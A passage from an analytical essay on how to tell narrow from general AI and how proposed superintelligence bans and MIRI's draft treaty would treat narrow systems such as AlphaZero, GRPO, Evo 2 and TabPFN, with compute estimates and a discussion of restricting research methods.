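where θ is the required level of skill, ω is the value placed on reaching it, P is priors and E is experience. GD, the *generalisation difficulty*, measures how far a good solution differs from one that would have been enough for the training situations. The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, so a learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets a lower score.

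Chollet defines P and GD with Kolmogorov complexity. If H(S) is the length of the shortest program S that solves the task, and H(S | X) is the length still needed when X is already available, then

P = (H(S) − H(S | start)) / H(S)

GD = H(S | start, train) / H(S)

Here "start" is the system before training, and "train" is the shortest program that does perfectly in the training situations. E adds up how much the data at each training step could have shortened the part of the solution that the system still lacked. If the system fails to absorb some information the first time, E counts it again when it reappears.

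Suppose the shortest strong chess program is 1,000 bits long. (A real one would be far longer.) Three systems reach the same playing strength:

| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast general learner | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Slow general learner | 0.10 | 4.50 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Hand-built program | 0.95 | 0 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.05 |

Both learners start with 100 of the 1,000 bits. The fast one learns the other 900 from one exposure, while the slow one needs five. The hand-built program starts with 950 bits, so at most 50 can be missing and its generalisation difficulty cannot exceed 0.05. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for deciding what a fair test should control than for scoring AlphaZero.

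AlphaZero would probably not do well on such a test, since it played 44 million games to learn chess. Chollet also observed in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. That is no longer true, given DeepMind's later work on video compression and matrix multiplication, but people did part of the work each time. For shogi, they wrote a new encoding and supplied the rules. Chollet therefore distinguishes a system's ability to handle situations it has not met from its ability to handle situations its developers had not foreseen either. AlphaZero's algorithm showed the first ability, but its move to shogi is little evidence of the second.

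Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. The distinction between a skill and the process that produces it is useful even to someone who would call the chess player intelligent.

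### Levels of AGI: judging the finished system

Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach in their Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) classification. They rate a system by its performance and the range of tasks it can do. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains, a "competent" general system has to match the median skilled adult across most tasks, an "expert" the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system has to outperform everyone.

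*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme and lists AlphaZero, AlphaFold and Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI. Stockfish was built only for chess, while AlphaZero's training algorithm was also used to master two other games, but the classification does not record this difference.

Morris and colleagues left the training process out of their ratings on principle. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their position as holding that capabilities, rather than the processes by which a system accomplishes its tasks, matter most. They meant the processes inside a working system, such as whether it reasons as a person does, and were not specifically dismissing the study of training methods. Still, two systems with the same abilities get the same rating however their developers made them.

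The scheme partly accounts for learning, because its "general" category includes the ability to learn new skills. However, that ability counts only if the finished system has it. AlphaZero's chess network does not, because its weights are fixed and further play cannot teach it shogi.

Another criticism is that the original scheme has only two degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five instead. More degrees would help rate systems such as Gato, which does hundreds of tasks but falls well short of human range. They would not change the rating of a network that plays one game.

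Levels of AGI is the more useful of the two approaches for judging what a system can do today, and it is far easier to apply. It gives little help in working out what the same developers could build next.

### Two teams with the same chess weights

Suppose two teams produce chess networks with identical weights. Team A started from random weights and used an algorithm like AlphaZero's. Team B spent years writing a program that contains tables of openings, pawn structures and endgames, along with rules for converting each entry directly into weights. No part of that program would help with any other problem. Real teams would never arrive at exactly the same weights, but assuming they did keeps the product fixed while the process varies.

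The networks choose the same moves and make the same mistakes, and neither can play shogi. Their files are identical, so nobody could tell by examining them which team made which. Levels of AGI would rate them the same.

If a customer then asks for a shogi player, Team A writes a new encoding, supplies the rules and runs the training again, while Team B has to start over. Chollet's measure would also distinguish the two teams' systems, because Team B's program contained nearly the whole solution from the beginning.

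This does not mean that Team A has advanced general AI. If it used a published algorithm unchanged, it has given other developers no new method. Team B might have contributed more by accident, for example by writing faster software for its chips.

Other developers may also find the weights useful, for example to generate recorded games like those Gato learned from, but the weights would be equally useful for this in both cases.

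### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero set off a dispute about how much people could learn about general AI from a very strong but narrow system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating "foom" for years, the idea that a single AI could improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world.

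In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He recalled Hanson doubting that "architecture" was very important. Both men used the word loosely to mean a system's basic design. Hanson put more weight on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on special-purpose components built by many companies.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessors without learning from human games, and it used one network instead of two. A single laboratory built it without a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from being unable to seriously challenge a professional to playing far better than any human.

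Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but argued that if general AI really required many specialised parts and slow progress in each domain, a system without human generality should need them even more. He also expected the objection that Go is a closed world where a program can produce its own experience, while much real knowledge has to be collected. He pointed out that people needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days, even though they had the same information about the game. He thought anyone who relied on the difficulty of collecting knowledge to keep AI progress slow should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

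Hanson replied that software already has many simple, general tools that outperform people. Computers sort lists far better than we do, and linear regression makes good predictions in many fields. AlphaGo Zero had added one more such tool, and he had never claimed that the set was complete. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and in such software the details matter more than the basic design. One new tool was therefore little evidence about whether a few of them would ever be enough. He thought the complexity of the most broadly capable systems, arguably including the human brain, would be better evidence.

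The two men mainly disagreed about how many tools general AI would need and how hard it would be to combine them. One new tool would be a quarter of the total if only four were needed, but it would hardly matter if there were 400 and connecting them took a vast amount of work. AlphaGo Zero could have appeared in either case. It was probably somewhat more likely in a world where simple methods tend to replace complicated ones, so Yudkowsky could reasonably count it as evidence, though not very strong evidence.

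Later systems have mostly supported his view of design. MuZero searched without using the rules, DreamerV3 used one configuration for over 150 tasks, and the transformer has worked for translation, proteins and robots. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a clear trend from specialised systems such as Deep Blue towards flexible ones such as OpenAI's o1. A language model of this kind handles law, arithmetic and programming with one network rather than a separate component for each.

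Other developments fit Hanson's view better. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and so rely on the accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Training them also takes a combination of methods, which for DeepSeek-R1 did not include the tree search that had worked so well in Go. Rival companies have also shared many of their tools, including the transformer and GRPO.

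On balance, Yudkowsky's claim that a few general methods can replace many specialised parts has held up better than Hanson's doubts about it. But most of the supporting evidence comes from later systems that work quite differently from AlphaGo Zero, and this evidence doesn't settle whether one AI could outgrow everyone else's.

### Drexler: a general process with bounded products

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to have general capability without a single general system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the fact that companies produce AI through research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can increasingly do. Drexler called the eventual result Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each provide a service, including developing new systems.

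For example, a hospital might ask the development service for a system that reads a new type of scan. The service would find data, choose an architecture, train a network and test it. A shipping company might then ask it for a route planner. Neither system could do the other's job, but the process that made them could also build systems for many other problems. Drexler wrote "Automated service development is general intelligence" in his slides for a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*.

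Drexler, like Chollet, separates learning from competence. A product can be extremely good at its task and be unable to learn another. But the process he calls general is much larger than one algorithm, since it includes all the tools and people involved in development. This makes AlphaZero's move to shogi easier to describe, because the engineers who wrote the shogi encoding are part of the process that had the general ability.

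However, a general process does not have to produce bounded products. Drexler expected the development services to create both narrow and broad products, and warned that they could make dangerous AI agents easier to build. A bounded task may also require broad knowledge. A translation system works better if its weights encode a lot of knowledge about the world, so a developer could perhaps retrain them for quite different purposes, even if the product only translates.

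Since 2019, the market has also moved toward broad language models, which AI companies sell directly and customers often specialise by writing instructions. The general ability is then in the product as well as in the process that built it.

### DiscoRL: weights that train other networks

Chollet's and Drexler's arguments both depend on distinguishing a learning process from its product. That distinction is harder to draw when training produces another learning method, stored as weights.

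DeepMind's DiscoRL, described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), is a method of this kind. People wrote the loss function used to train AlphaZero's network. DiscoRL replaces such a formula with a neural network, the *meta-network*. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards, and its output defines the loss that the agent is trained to reduce.

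The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it gives useless instructions. Many agents learn from it at the same time, each in its own environment. The system measures how well they do afterwards and calculates how changing the meta-network's weights would have improved their performance. It uses the result, called a *meta-gradient*, to adjust the meta-network before the agents continue.

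A toy example shows how a learning rule can itself be improved. Suppose an agent has one weight, w, and its performance is −(w − 2)², which is best at w = 2. The learning rule adds a number m to w. If w starts at 0 and m is 0.5, the agent moves to 0.5 and scores −2.25. The slope of the score with respect to m is −2(0.5 − 2) = 3, so a larger m would have been better. A step of 0.1 times the slope raises m to 0.8. The next agent to start from 0 moves to 0.8 and scores −1.44. The weight w belongs to one agent, while m is part of the rule that every agent uses, and in DiscoRL a whole network takes the place of m.

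Oh and colleagues produced two versions of the rule and tested them on environments that had played no part in their discovery.

| Rule | Discovered on | Tested on unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same 57, plus ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of 16 games with randomised levels, and DMLab-30 has 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a simple survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. None of these environments was used to develop the rule, but each agent still trained in the environment where it was tested.

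DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them on several benchmarks. It got stronger as the team added environments to the discovery stage, and it also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in discovery. The agents could make extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and some of these signalled large rewards in advance. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), had called it an open question whether an automated search could find alternatives to basic concepts of this kind.

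All the tests used games or simulated worlds that supply a reward, so they do not show that the rule would help with a task that has none. It is also hard to say how well this way of finding a rule compares with others. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises a severe lack of comparisons between approaches.

### TabPFN: weights that learn from a new table

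TabPFN is a transformer that fills in missing entries in one column of a table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it once, on about 100 million artificial data sets. A program created each data set by drawing a random diagram of causes and effects, sending random numbers through it, and recording the values at some points as columns. The program hid some entries in one column, and the network learned to predict them from the rest of the table.

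Suppose a hospital has a table of 200 patients with their age, blood pressure and whether they later had a stroke, and wants to predict the stroke risk of another 20. It enters all 220 rows into TabPFN together. In the network's attention layers, each cell draws on the other cells in its row and then on the other cells in its column. One pass through the network gives a probability for each new patient. The weights do not change, and the next user can give the same network a table on the hardness of metal alloys. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the network learns from examples in its input. They first observed it in large language models.

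Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight ordinary graphics cards, or about 2,700 GPU-hours. Hollmann and colleagues then tested it on real data sets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 feature columns. The main competitor was CatBoost, a widely used program based on decision trees, which has to train a new model for each table.

| Test | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 29 classification data sets, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
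| 29 classification data sets, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| 28 regression data sets, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| 28 regression data sets, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

Classification means predicting a category, and regression means predicting a number. Scores are scaled on each data set so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which exaggerates small differences when all the methods perform about equally well. On the classification tests, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest competitors that had been tuned for four hours. Only TabPFN used a graphics card, although the team found that the other methods would not have benefited from one.

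Other researchers have since used TabPFN in several fields. *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs via structure-based energy calculations* includes it among the methods for predicting how well short pieces of RNA switch off genes. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* used it to classify antibodies, but left it out of one task because the 813,878 training examples were far more than TabPFN was designed for. Its advantage may depend on the field. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, a 2026 study, found that established methods predicted clinical outcomes as well as models of TabPFN's kind.

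TabPFN is hard to classify as narrow or general. It performs only one clearly defined task, filling in a column of a table. But the column can be about patients, alloys or house prices, and TabPFN learns each subject from the table it receives.

### Whether the line holds

One can still separate the learner from its product in both systems.

| | DiscoRL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| How developers made the learner | Meta-learning on 57 or 103 environments | Training on artificial tables |
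| The learner | The meta-network's weights | The transformer's weights |
| What the learner produces | An agent's weights for one game | A stored state for one table |

TabPFN can optionally save its state after processing the rows with known answers, then reuse it for new rows. For a table with 10,000 training rows and 10 columns, this cuts prediction time on an ordinary processor from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds. The saved state is useful only for that table, much as a chess network is useful only for chess.

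Chollet's terms therefore still apply, but they describe roles rather than kinds of file. DiscoRL's meta-network is a skill program relative to the meta-learning that produced it and an intelligent system relative to an agent that it trains to play NetHack.

The simpler rule that weights are narrow and methods are general fits AlphaZero, since anyone who copied its chess weights would get a chess player and no way to train anything else. The rule fails for DiscoRL and TabPFN, where transferring the weights means transferring the method. For example, DeepMind has published the weights of Disco103 under an open-source licence, and anyone who downloads them gets a method for training new agents.

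Large language models are a mixed case, because their weights contain both many finished skills and some ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The fact that a system's weights are fixed therefore doesn't settle whether it can acquire new skills. To find out, a tester has to give the system an unfamiliar problem with a few examples, or use it to train another network, and measure what is learned.

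## What exemptions for narrow AI restrict: models, computing power or methods

An exemption for narrow AI can apply to finished models, to further training of existing weights, to training runs below a certain size, or to research on methods. A chess network would qualify under almost any test of what a finished model can do, but lawmakers would have to decide separately whether the network's developers may keep improving the algorithm that trained it.

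### Rules about finished models

Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence applies to models. Their summary contains no separate exemption for narrow AI, which falls outside the ban because it isn't capable enough to meet the definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders announced the bill on 3 September and again called for a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up rules and a process for reviewing models.

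A large protein predictor is clearly outside the ban, but it might fall under the pause, because Sanders and Casar do not define "advanced AI" in the summary. Penalties for violating either the ban or the pause include up to 20 years in prison.

A rule about models leaves scientists free to choose their methods and directly targets the systems people are worried about. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states a preference for limiting training according to what the resulting system can do, but says nobody can confidently predict this before training it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would work only if the agency noticed it in time.

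### Computing power in the MIRI draft

A paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains the full text of a draft agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training runs by their size in FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data in advance, and need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
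| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The upper limit is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its general language model V3. On 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, a training run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years. Sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, is also the most computing power anyone could keep in one cluster outside a monitored facility.

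The authors call these numbers guesses, and they changed at least one of them while working on the draft. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) put the limit for unmonitored clusters at eight H100s.

The limits apply regardless of what the model learns, so developers of narrow AI have to apply for an exemption. The coalition's technical body can exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, or anything else its director-general considers safe. An exemption can allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for a smaller run. The United States and China can each veto an exemption.

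Under Article II of the draft, the coalition assumes that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the developer can't argue afterwards that the system was narrow.

The draft regulates existing weights by limiting further training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had openly released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those weights, but think the coalition could prevent large modifications. The limit could also affect narrow projects. For example, a hospital group turning an existing general model into a medical specialist would reach the limit at a tenth of the computing power it could use, with approval, to train a new model from scratch.

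### Methods: the whitelist and Article VIII

One of the draft's two restrictions on methods limits their use. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. Techniques include architectures, optimisers, ways of generating data and reinforcement learning algorithms, but not prompting, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Article VIII restricts research on improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computing power needed. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways of training outside monitored facilities. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, meaning that researchers may do it under monitoring.

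The draft permits and encourages application-specific research if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the article in similar terms.

A broader version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The wording in the site's *Article VIII* and its full text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, differs from MIRI's on several points that matter to narrow AI.

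| | MIRI draft, November 2025 | Book website |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricted if they significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing power needed | Restricted if they improve frontier methods' results or efficiency at all |
| AI research outside machine learning | Restricted if it materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | All restricted |
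| Application-specific research | Permitted and encouraged, with the condition above | No such clause |
| Exemptions from the training limits | Technical body decides, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Two-thirds of a 15-member council |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval needed | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days |

In both versions, some restricted research is controlled rather than banned. But the broader wording would bring far more scientists under supervision, because it would cover any improvement in efficiency, even a saving of two percent.

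The narrower wording also has a weakness, because it depends on the phrase "general cognitive capabilities", which the MIRI draft does not define. Officials in the technical body's Research Controls division would have to decide case by case what the phrase means, and could later change what it covers.

### AlphaZero under the two drafts

A laboratory that wanted to train AlphaZero for chess under such an agreement would first need to know how much computing power the run would take. This can be roughly estimated from DeepMind's figures and the network size used earlier. The main part of the network has about 23.6 million weights and uses each one once for each of the board's 64 squares. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so evaluating a position takes about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP.

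AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself and ran 800 simulations per move. If games averaged 100 moves, counting both sides, the program evaluated about 3.5 trillion positions, for a total of 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. If they averaged 80 moves, the total was 8.5 × 10²¹. The run was therefore close enough to the monitoring limit that the average game length could determine whether the laboratory needed approval.

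Nearly all of this computation is self-play. Adjusting the weights took less than 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The drafts therefore had to specify whether self-play counts, and both include it in their definition of a training run.

A laboratory slightly over the limit could probably get below it. Wu improved AlphaZero's method in ways that are not specific to Go, which cut the computation needed to train his Go program by a factor of about 3.6, and some of these improvements should also help in chess. With 16 H100s, the laboratory could then train its chess player in a few days without telling anyone.

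Neither version of Article VIII is aimed at a laboratory that runs AlphaZero's published algorithm unchanged, but inventing that algorithm in 2017 could have been restricted. Under the MIRI draft, DeepMind could have argued that it trained only game players, which are not general-purpose systems. A sceptical official could have replied that DeepMind's own paper called the method "a general reinforcement learning algorithm". In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Article II's definition of frontier methods gives reinforcement learning algorithms as an example, so the work would probably have counted as restricted research.

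### GRPO and Evo 2 under the two drafts

DeepSeek's mathematics model is harder to classify because it was a language model from the start. It has 7 billion weights, and training a model of that size from scratch passes 10²² FLOP after about 240 billion word pieces, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each word piece.

Adding GRPO to an existing model takes much less computing power. DeepSeek had the model write 64 answers to each question, with at most 1,024 word pieces per answer. If generating the answers, scoring them, comparing them with the reference model and training on them takes 12 operations per weight for each word piece, one question requires at most 5.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A developer could then use about 1.8 million questions before reaching 10²² FLOP, so the training limits would not prevent a small team from inventing GRPO.

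Article VIII has no minimum size, so it could still apply. Under the MIRI draft, GRPO's inventors could argue that it mainly saves memory and doesn't dramatically reduce the computing power needed. They would have more trouble claiming the exemption for applications. Mathematics is a single subject, but solving its problems takes reasoning that is useful in many others, and DeepSeek was using the algorithm for its general models within three months. Under the book website's wording, the restriction would fairly clearly apply, since GRPO makes training more efficient.

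Evo 2 raises the opposite problem, because it is clearly specialised but very large. Training its biggest version took an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than twice the MIRI draft's upper limit and not far below the figure for DeepSeek-V3. A limit based only on the number of operations can't separate a DNA model from a chatbot, so Evo 2's developers would need an exemption or would have to stop training after about 4.2 trillion of their 9.3 trillion letters of DNA.

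Ku and colleagues would probably also need to get their architecture onto the whitelist, because the draft does not say that an exemption from the size limit covers new techniques. Even their preparatory work would have needed approval. To compare layer patterns, they trained networks with 7 billion weights on 400 billion letters, which comes to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP for each pattern.

It is hard to predict whether the coalition would grant the exemption. The draft lists drug discovery among the research it encourages, and a DNA model is some distance from superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues also list new biological weapons among the dangers of AI, and either superpower could object.

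| | Chess AlphaZero | GRPO for mathematics | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated FLOP | About 10²² | Below 10²² for up to 1.8 million questions | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training limits | Borderline for monitoring | No approval needed | Prohibited without an exemption |
| MIRI's Article VIII | Probably permitted | Unclear | DNA research permitted, new architecture unclear |
| Book website's Article VIII | Restricted when the algorithm was new | Restricted | New architecture restricted |

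The training limits are strictest on the DNA model and have no effect on GRPO, although GRPO was the one that a general AI developer adopted within months. A country that restricted computing power but not methods would not restrict work like GRPO.

### The argument from exempt research to general AI

The case against exempting narrow AI on the basis of its products goes roughly as follows:

1. Exempt projects develop new training methods.
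2. Some of these methods also work for general systems.
3. Developers of general systems can adopt them at a tolerable cost.
4. A ban that exempts narrow products therefore leaves open a route to general AI.

Most people who train a specialised model use standard methods and make no improvements that others would want. But a ban that exempts specialised models might change who works on them. Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build weapons. The nearest equivalent for an AI researcher would be a job applying AI to medicine, weather or materials. Many of the people best able to invent general methods could then move to exempt work, where their old skills would be most useful.

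Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. GRPO was used to train a mathematics model and later general ones, and PPO was used to train simulated robots and later language models.

The third premise is the weakest. Most changes to the transformer failed to help when other teams tried them, and a method that works in a small network may stop working in a larger one. A developer of general AI would have to run large experiments to find out whether a method still works. The same ban would make those experiments illegal, and inspectors would be most likely to notice them.

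Even if all three premises hold, the route may matter little, because the most important methods are already public. Someone who broke the ban tomorrow could use the transformer, PPO and GRPO without any help from a protein laboratory. Exempt research could add only methods invented from now on.

The limits on computing power would still apply. A new algorithm from a weather project would be of limited use to a company that could not legally train anything above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the algorithm was not on the whitelist, the company could not use it above 10²² FLOP.

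### Why Scher and colleagues would restrict research anyway

Scher and colleagues reply that a fixed limit on computing power gets weaker over time. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, results that now take 10²⁴ FLOP would soon be possible on an unmonitored cluster.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
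|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

The requirement would fall below the monitoring limit after just over four years. The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

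They also worry that the computation needed could drop suddenly. They use an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at once. An approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips, and limits based on chips would then not help much.

This is a good reason to restrict some research, but the threefold figure may exaggerate the danger from exempt projects. It describes a period when large companies were competing to build better general models and could test ideas at any scale they could afford. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. If nobody may train above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody can get the gains that appear only in larger runs, so the limit on computing power also somewhat slows progress in algorithms.

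In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminalising such research would also cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of the previous level, a figure he calls speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a crude assumption, a threefold gain would take at least ten years instead of one.

But that guess is about research that an agreement would outlaw. Work on exempt applications would continue and might well grow. If that work produced even a fifth of today's gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, the computation needed would fall threefold every five years. Exempt research would then become the main legal source of better methods.

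### What restricting methods would cost

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend it only as necessary for preventing superintelligence. They hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

Much of the science that people want to protect involves AI research, though. DeepMind improved its protein predictor partly by changing the network, and Evo 2's developers needed an architecture that could handle very long sequences. Under the book website's wording, scientists might have to submit such work for monitoring, or abandon it if the agency classified it as banned. MIRI's wording would spare most of it, provided officials were lenient in judging what advances general capabilities.

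People who want to prevent superintelligence usually don't want to lose these benefits. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which Scher and colleagues cite as another proposal of this kind, includes "What We Should Build Instead" in its subtitle. Stricter government controls on methods leave less that developers can build.

Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use tools for monitoring researchers to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate work, and that even well-meaning officials could do collateral damage by writing the rules badly. Some of the tools he considers are intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' computers and secure workplaces where they can't bring their own phones.

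In the United States, suppressing training methods also raises a constitutional objection. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy is compatible with free speech, and the question remains open. A better training algorithm is much further from a weapon than a bomb design is, so a court might be less willing to let the government suppress it.

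### Deciding which methods are general

Any rule that restricts general methods and exempts narrow ones needs a way to tell them apart. Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should restrict and focuses on how countries could check compliance.

An exemption could require every project to declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions. This test would be cheap to administer and would exclude projects whose declared task was as broad as predicting text. But it would still allow work on general training methods. AlphaGo Zero would have passed with Go as its task, and DeepMind soon applied the same method to chess.

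Another option is to ask developers to show, by removing parts of a system, that it depends on knowledge of its domain. AlphaFold 2 and KataGo would do fairly well on this test. But a competitor can remove the same parts. KataGo's knowledge of Go made it faster to train, but its general improvements are just as easy to copy.

The most direct test would be to try a method in an unrelated domain and restrict it if it works there. If applied to every method, this test would restrict the convolutional network and the transformer, and with them most of the AI used in modern science. Testing only new methods would be expensive and often give the wrong answer, because many methods fail at first when their settings are wrong. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that a small trial could miss the most important methods.

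A rule could also depend on a model's training data. Scher suggests, for example, that an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below some level on tests of AI research skill. He aims to prevent AI systems from doing the restricted research themselves. A chess model or a DNA model would meet both conditions without an exemption. DeepSeek's mathematics model might not, since DeepSeek built it on a coding model. Scientists would find this rule simpler to follow, but it again concerns models and would not stop people from inventing methods.

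### Checking research, or checking what people train

A government would have to find the research before it could apply any of these tests. Scher discusses his colleague Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. In his 2025 talk, he had called verifying the research ban "one of the sort of weak points in our current plan".

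TabPFN shows how much a small project can achieve. Its training took about 2,700 hours on ordinary graphics cards. Even if each card had matched an H100 at full speed, training would have used less than 10²² FLOP. The people enforcing an agreement that relied on training limits would have no reason to examine the project.

Known laboratories are easier to oversee. Scher suggests that they could register their research plans in advance, and that an AI system could read their code and flag, for example, a new training algorithm. He admits that predicting the later effects of research is inherently difficult. Software may recognise that an algorithm is new, but a weather laboratory and its inspectors would struggle to say whether it will ever be useful for language models.

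For that reason, his proposal to review training runs on large monitored clusters looks more promising. Inspectors would check that each run used only methods that were already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. They could leave the weather laboratory alone while it developed its algorithm, and step in when someone tried to use it to train a large general model. MIRI's whitelist works similarly. The coalition could combine either approach with an exemption allowing scientists to use new methods in their own field, but it would still have to verify that a large run declared as a weather model really was one.

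This approach controls the transfer of a method instead of its invention, so it would hinder science much less. Its one large gap is that inspectors can check only the clusters they know about, so a secret project could take a published algorithm from an exempt field and use it on hidden chips. For a few years, the project would need so many chips that intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of finding them. After that, the chance of detection would depend on how quickly the methods had improved.
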